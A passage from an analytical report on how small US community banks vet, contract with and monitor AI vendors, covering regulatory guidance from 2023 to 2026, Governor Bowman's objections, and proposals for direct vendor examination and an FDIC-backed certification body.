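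Bowman has pointed to the same shortage of data and staff in accounting for loan losses. In *Opening remarks* to a conference of community bankers on May 14, Bowman (2026) objected to a standard that requires banks to forecast losses over the life of their loans. She said the forecasts require specialized staff and extensive data, which burden community banks without meaningful benefit. A community bank that buys a score avoids the work of building a model, but it still has too few loans to test the score.

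Benchmarking can help, and the Financial Stability Board recommends it especially where there are too few outcomes. It works best when the comparison uses different data or methods. A small bank can compare the vendor's score with its loan officers' judgment. In the same May remarks, Bowman praised lending based on relationships, history and character, which she said "no algorithm can replicate". If she is right, officers know things about borrowers that are missing from the vendor's data, and their disagreements with the score are worth studying. But their judgment also needs checking against results, and a bank with 100 loans cannot check it much better than it can check the score.

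The vendor may have results from hundreds of thousands of loans in many regions, so a shock in one region affects them less. The small bank therefore needs the vendor's predicted and actual default rates on loans that weren't used to develop the model, with the number of loans and the years they cover. It also needs separate figures for borrowers like its own, because a score that works well across the country can still fail for farmers in one county.

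## Choosing and overseeing AI vendors at a small bank

A small bank depends on the vendor for those figures and often has little power to demand them. Ni (2026) reports in *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* that community banks rely on vendors to keep up with AI, and that their executives want regulatory standards that account for the added risk. These banks usually want fewer rules, but a vendor that ignores one small bank's questions has more reason to answer when every bank has to ask them.

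The vendor is often the bank's core service provider. Three companies, Fiserv, FIS and Jack Henry, hold most of the American market. In a November request for information, the OCC (2025) counted AI among the services that support core functions, and warned that consolidation among providers can weaken community banks' negotiating power. Leaving a provider is also hard. PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) points to opaque pricing and to deconversion fees, which a bank pays to move its accounts elsewhere. An AI tool from the core provider is convenient because the provider already holds the bank's data, but buying it makes the bank more dependent on that provider.

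The American Fintech Council's *AFC Comment Letter on Community Bank Engagement with Core Service Providers* also supports regulatory efforts to reduce this concentration. The council represents both banks and technology firms, and some of the technology firms would presumably gain if banks bought less from core providers.

### The 2023 guidance applied to a loan-file assistant

The Federal Reserve's 2023 *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* covers any business arrangement between a bank and another entity. It therefore applies to the $2 billion bank's generative assistant, which SR 26-2 leaves out. The agencies divide a vendor relationship into planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. If a small software company sells the assistant and runs it on a large AI developer's language model, the developer is a subcontractor.

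In the planning stage, the bank works out what it wants from the tool, whether its staff can oversee the vendor and what it would do if the vendor failed. It also decides whether the tool supports a "critical" activity, such as one with significant effects on customers. The assistant probably doesn't, because loan officers can read the files themselves if it stops working. Buying it can still be fairly risky, even if it poses little model risk, because loan files contain tax returns and account numbers. The agencies' companion guide for community banks, the Federal Reserve's *Third-Party Risk Management*, lists access to sensitive data as a possible sign of higher risk.

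The agencies list 14 areas to consider in due diligence, and the most useful here are information security and subcontractors. The bank should ask where the vendor and the AI developer process the files, how long each keeps them and whose employees can read them. It should also ask whether the vendor could switch to another developer's model. The vendor may offer a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, in which an outside auditor assesses its controls. That report may show that the vendor restricts access to the files, but it won't show that the summaries are accurate.

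When a vendor is too new to have a record or refuses to share what the bank requests, the agencies advise the bank to document what information is missing and look for ways to reduce the risk, including choosing a different vendor. For example, a bank could remove account numbers from the files before the assistant processes them.

The contract matters most for customer data. According to the agencies, effective contracts typically bar a vendor and its subcontractors from using customer information except to provide the service or comply with the law. A contract for generative AI should state whether "the service" includes training or improving a model, since a vendor could argue that it does.

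The agencies also suggest requiring notice of significant operational changes, such as mergers and new subcontractors, but they don't mention new versions of an AI model. The bank should ask for notice of those separately, early enough to test each new version before it goes live.

Contracts often give a bank the right to audit its vendor, and the agencies extend this right to relevant subcontractors. A bank with forty employees won't audit a large AI developer, and the developer would probably refuse if it tried. A right to receive independent audit reports and the vendor's own test results is more realistic. The agencies acknowledge that some banks have limited negotiating power and say that banks may gain an advantage by negotiating as a group.

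Once the bank uses the assistant, some failures will be harder to notice than an outage. For example, after an update, the assistant might start to leave second mortgages out of its summaries while writing as fluently as before. The bank can keep twenty old files whose contents it knows, run them through the assistant every month and after each update, and compare the results. It should also watch the vendor for late audit reports, security breaches and signs of financial trouble.

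The bank has to plan for ending the contract when it signs it. The agencies suggest terms that allow an orderly transition without prohibitive expense and require the timely return or destruction of data. The bank needs proof that the AI developer behind the assistant has also deleted the files, including any copies in its logs. Leaving should be fairly easy if the bank bought the assistant separately, but if it came as part of a long core contract, the bank may have to keep paying for it after it stops using it.

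### Bowman's objections to the guidance

In 2020 Bowman proposed that regulators share their assessments of service providers with banks and write a guide to due diligence. Sharing the assessments was the more ambitious idea, because a regulator can see things in a vendor's records that a small bank cannot. The agencies published a guide to due diligence on financial technology companies in August 2021. They do not appear to have made sharing the assessments routine, since the OCC was still considering better access to them in late 2025.

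The Federal Reserve's governors split over the joint guidance the agencies issued in June 2023, according to RegReport's *Guidance for risk management in third-party relationships issued by agencies* (2023). Christopher Waller supported it. In *Statement on Third Party Risk Management Guidance by Governor Michelle W. Bowman*, Bowman (2023) wrote that she strongly supported appropriate expectations for managing third-party risk but could not support the guidance.

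Bowman's main objection was that the agencies applied the same expectations to all banks and gave small ones no tools for meeting them. The agencies had promised such tools without a timeline, and she wondered why they were in a "rush to publish" before the tools were ready. The Federal Reserve's own regional supervisors had said that community banks would need more help. She also said the text didn't make clear whether those banks could still rely on earlier guidance, tools and feedback from examiners.

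The charge that the agencies expect the same of every bank is somewhat overstated, because they told banks to tailor their practices to their size, complexity and risk, as Bowman acknowledged. Her point about tools is stronger. The agencies list 11 factors for planning, 14 for due diligence and 17 for contracts, so a small bank has 42 to consider before it starts using a product. The agencies say these are examples and won't all apply to every vendor, but each bank has to work out which ones do. That is a lot of work for a bank without a vendor specialist, which may find it safest to cover all 42 in case an examiner asks.

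The agencies supplied the missing guide in May 2024, eleven months later. The Federal Reserve's *Third-Party Risk Management* (2024), the letter that introduced it, applies to banks with $10 billion or less in assets. Michael Emancipator of the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), the small banks' trade group, called it "almost a guide to how to read that guidance", Banking Dive reported. The guide answered part of Bowman's objection. But according to RegReport's *Joint guidance offers approach for managing third-party relationship risks at community banks* (2024), the agencies said it was not a substitute for the 2023 text, so a careful small bank had to read both.

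In remarks in April 2026, Bowman called the third-party guidance vague and asked how regulators should treat vendor-provided AI tools under it, but did not answer the question. She added that banks of all sizes were worried about access to Anthropic's Mythos model. They had reason to worry, because a criminal who could use such a model might find weaknesses in a bank's software before the bank did.

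For a small bank, though, its vendors' access probably matters more than its own. The bank doesn't have the source code of its core system and couldn't repair it, so it needs to know whether the core provider searches that code for weaknesses with the best available tools, and how quickly it fixes what it finds. The bank can ask about this in due diligence, under information security.

Bowman returned to the subject on September 29 at the 2026 Community Bank Cyber Workshop, in *Opening remarks by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* that she said boards and managers should be active in preventing cyber incidents and supervisors should tailor their oversight to a bank's size and complexity. Directors can ask about a vendor's security, but when a bank buys nearly all its software, the vendor does much of the prevention.

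### The 2026 third-party proposal

By then the agencies and the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, had published the 2026 third-party proposal. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) compares the proposal with the existing guidance. In both, the agencies tell banks to fit their oversight to their size and to the risk of each relationship. The guidance would remain non-binding, and banks would remain responsible for what vendors do on their behalf.

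The biggest change is a reduction in detail. The agencies would replace the five stages with four components: identifying risks, overseeing them in proportion to their significance, deciding which remaining risks to accept, and governance. They would drop the lists of factors for contracts and monitoring. A bank could also choose not to keep an extensive inventory of low-risk vendors, and examiners would consider its "reasonable judgment" about risk. That last change could help a small bank a good deal, because a short, sensible written assessment might be enough.

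The agencies would also drop the category of critical activities. A relationship would instead be "higher-risk" if its disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of law, or could materially harm the bank's finances and was reasonably likely to occur. This definition fits Bowman's emphasis on material financial risk but works poorly for the loan-file assistant. An outage would do little harm, but a leak of borrowers' tax returns could do a lot, and it is unclear whether a leak counts as a disruption if the assistant keeps running. The 2023 guidance is clearer here because it treats significant effects on customers as a reason in themselves for closer oversight.

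The agencies acknowledge that banks have read the 2023 guidance as discouraging deals with newer firms. Their proposal would let a bank decide that other strengths make up for a vendor's short operating history or for information it may not share. That would make it easier to choose the small company's assistant over the core provider's version.

The draft is less certain to cure the vagueness Bowman complained of. The agencies call the 2023 text "overly detailed", but even a long list is vague in practice if nobody says which items matter for a given vendor. Removing the list would shorten the text, but a small bank still wouldn't know how much checking is enough.

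The Federal Reserve has proposed a separate guide for traditional community banks, which could supply the missing detail. It is drafting the guide while the main text is still open to comment, as Bowman said the agencies should have done in 2023. But the guide is only for banks the Federal Reserve supervises. The three agencies plan to rescind their existing third-party guidance when they finish the new text, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). If the joint 2024 guide is also rescinded, small banks under the OCC and the FDIC could end up with less practical help than they have now.

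Comments on both drafts are due by December 16, 2026, a month later than the agencies first planned. Four trade groups, including the ICBA and the American Bankers Association, had asked for the extra time, saying their members had questions about how to apply the due diligence and contracting practices, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Regulators Extend Third-Party Risk Comment Deadline to Dec. 16* (2026). Small banks most need clear advice on those two subjects.

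The industry's earlier comments suggest the wording of the guidance is only part of the problem. According to Independent Banker's *ICBA shares feedback on core providers with OCC*, the ICBA wrote to the OCC that principles-based guidance on third parties was "generally appropriate" but objected to inconsistent or overly prescriptive application. A joint industry report, *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026), also criticizes inconsistent application. If examiners are the main source of the burden, the agencies will have to retrain them as well as rewrite the guidance.

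### Whether lighter guidance helps a bank with little bargaining power

Lighter guidance reduces what a bank has to document, but it does not make a vendor disclose its test results, accept an audit or lower its exit fee. The bank also still answers for the vendor's mistakes. Lighter guidance could even weaken the bank's negotiating position. A small bank can now show a vendor the agencies' list of contract terms and explain that examiners may ask about the right to audit. If the agencies drop the list, the vendor can more easily reply that regulators no longer mention that right.

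The best argument for lighter guidance is that it could increase competition among vendors. If checking a new vendor takes months, a small bank will tend to buy AI from the core provider it has already checked. The ICBA made this point, saying that prescriptive application of the guidance can reinforce reliance on legacy providers. Faster checks would let banks consider more vendors, and a bank that can credibly go elsewhere gets better terms. This argument is plausible for a stand-alone tool such as the loan-file assistant, but much less so for the core system, where the cost of moving thousands of accounts matters far more than the cost of due diligence.

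### Examining vendors directly

Regulators have traditionally held banks responsible for overseeing their vendors, but the OCC's 2025 request for information suggested it might be interested in regulating vendors more directly, according to Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025). Hudson Cook's *OCC Requests Feedback on Community Banks’ Engagement* notes that the OCC can already examine certain vendor services as if the bank performed them itself.

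On the day they published the third-party proposal, the agencies issued a statement on risk-based supervision of certain services that core providers sell to community banks. Campbell (2026) reported in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* that the agencies planned more oversight and said these firms sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. Campbell calls the document a proposed rule, but the OCC lists it as an interagency statement, which would not bind core providers the way a rule does.

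Direct examination of vendors deals with the imbalance of power between them and small banks better than any guidance for banks could. An examiner can demand records that a vendor would refuse to a $2 billion bank, and one examination can benefit hundreds of the vendor's customers. It could also catch a flaw in a credit score that many small banks buy. It works less well for AI developers, which may have a contract with the vendor but not with the bank, and which can change a model several times between examinations. Regulators would also need more AI specialists, and Bowman has admitted that they struggle to hire them.

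The OCC has also floated a public database of vendors' performance, a registry of contract terms and better access to examination reports, according to American Banker's *OCC simplifies AML rules, explores 'anticompetitive' cores*. Access to the reports comes close to what Bowman proposed in 2020. The registry would increase a small bank's bargaining power the most, because the bank could see which terms the vendor had already granted to others. Vendors would probably resist it for the same reason.

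### The FDIC's plan for a standards body

The FDIC is working with trade groups on an independent body to certify vendors, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). Lucy (2026) reported in *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* that the talks were still at an early stage in August. The third-party proposal would allow for such a body, since it recognizes that banks can take part in standard-setting organizations to reduce third-party risk.

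*Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), a draft term sheet dated July 21, describes a body that would write or adopt standards. Independent assessors would test vendors and individual products against those standards. A certificate would give banks a "green light to consider" a product. Participation would be voluntary, and a bank could still use an uncertified vendor.

The main benefit is that banks would stop repeating one another's work. Suppose 300 banks each spend 50 hours checking the same vendor, or 15,000 hours in all. If a certificate replaced 30 of those hours at each bank, they would save 9,000 hours, minus the hours the assessors spent. Each bank would still need the other 20 hours to test the product on its own files and settle the contract, which the certifying body would not negotiate.

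Under the draft, examiners would accept a bank's reliance on a certificate when it takes on a vendor and would not penalize it for that decision. This legal protection would not cover managing the vendor badly afterward. The division is sensible because a certificate reveals little about how a particular bank uses a product. For example, a certified loan-file assistant is still dangerous if officers approve loans without opening the files.

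The drafters have not yet settled how to fund the body. It could charge for certification, but that would give it a reason to please vendors, much as credit rating agencies had reason to please the issuers who paid them before the 2008 financial crisis. The drafters also have to decide which product changes would require a new review. This may be the hardest question for AI, because a certificate for one model may be of little use after the vendor replaces it. But if every update triggered a full review, vendors might delay improvements, including security fixes, or stay out of the program.
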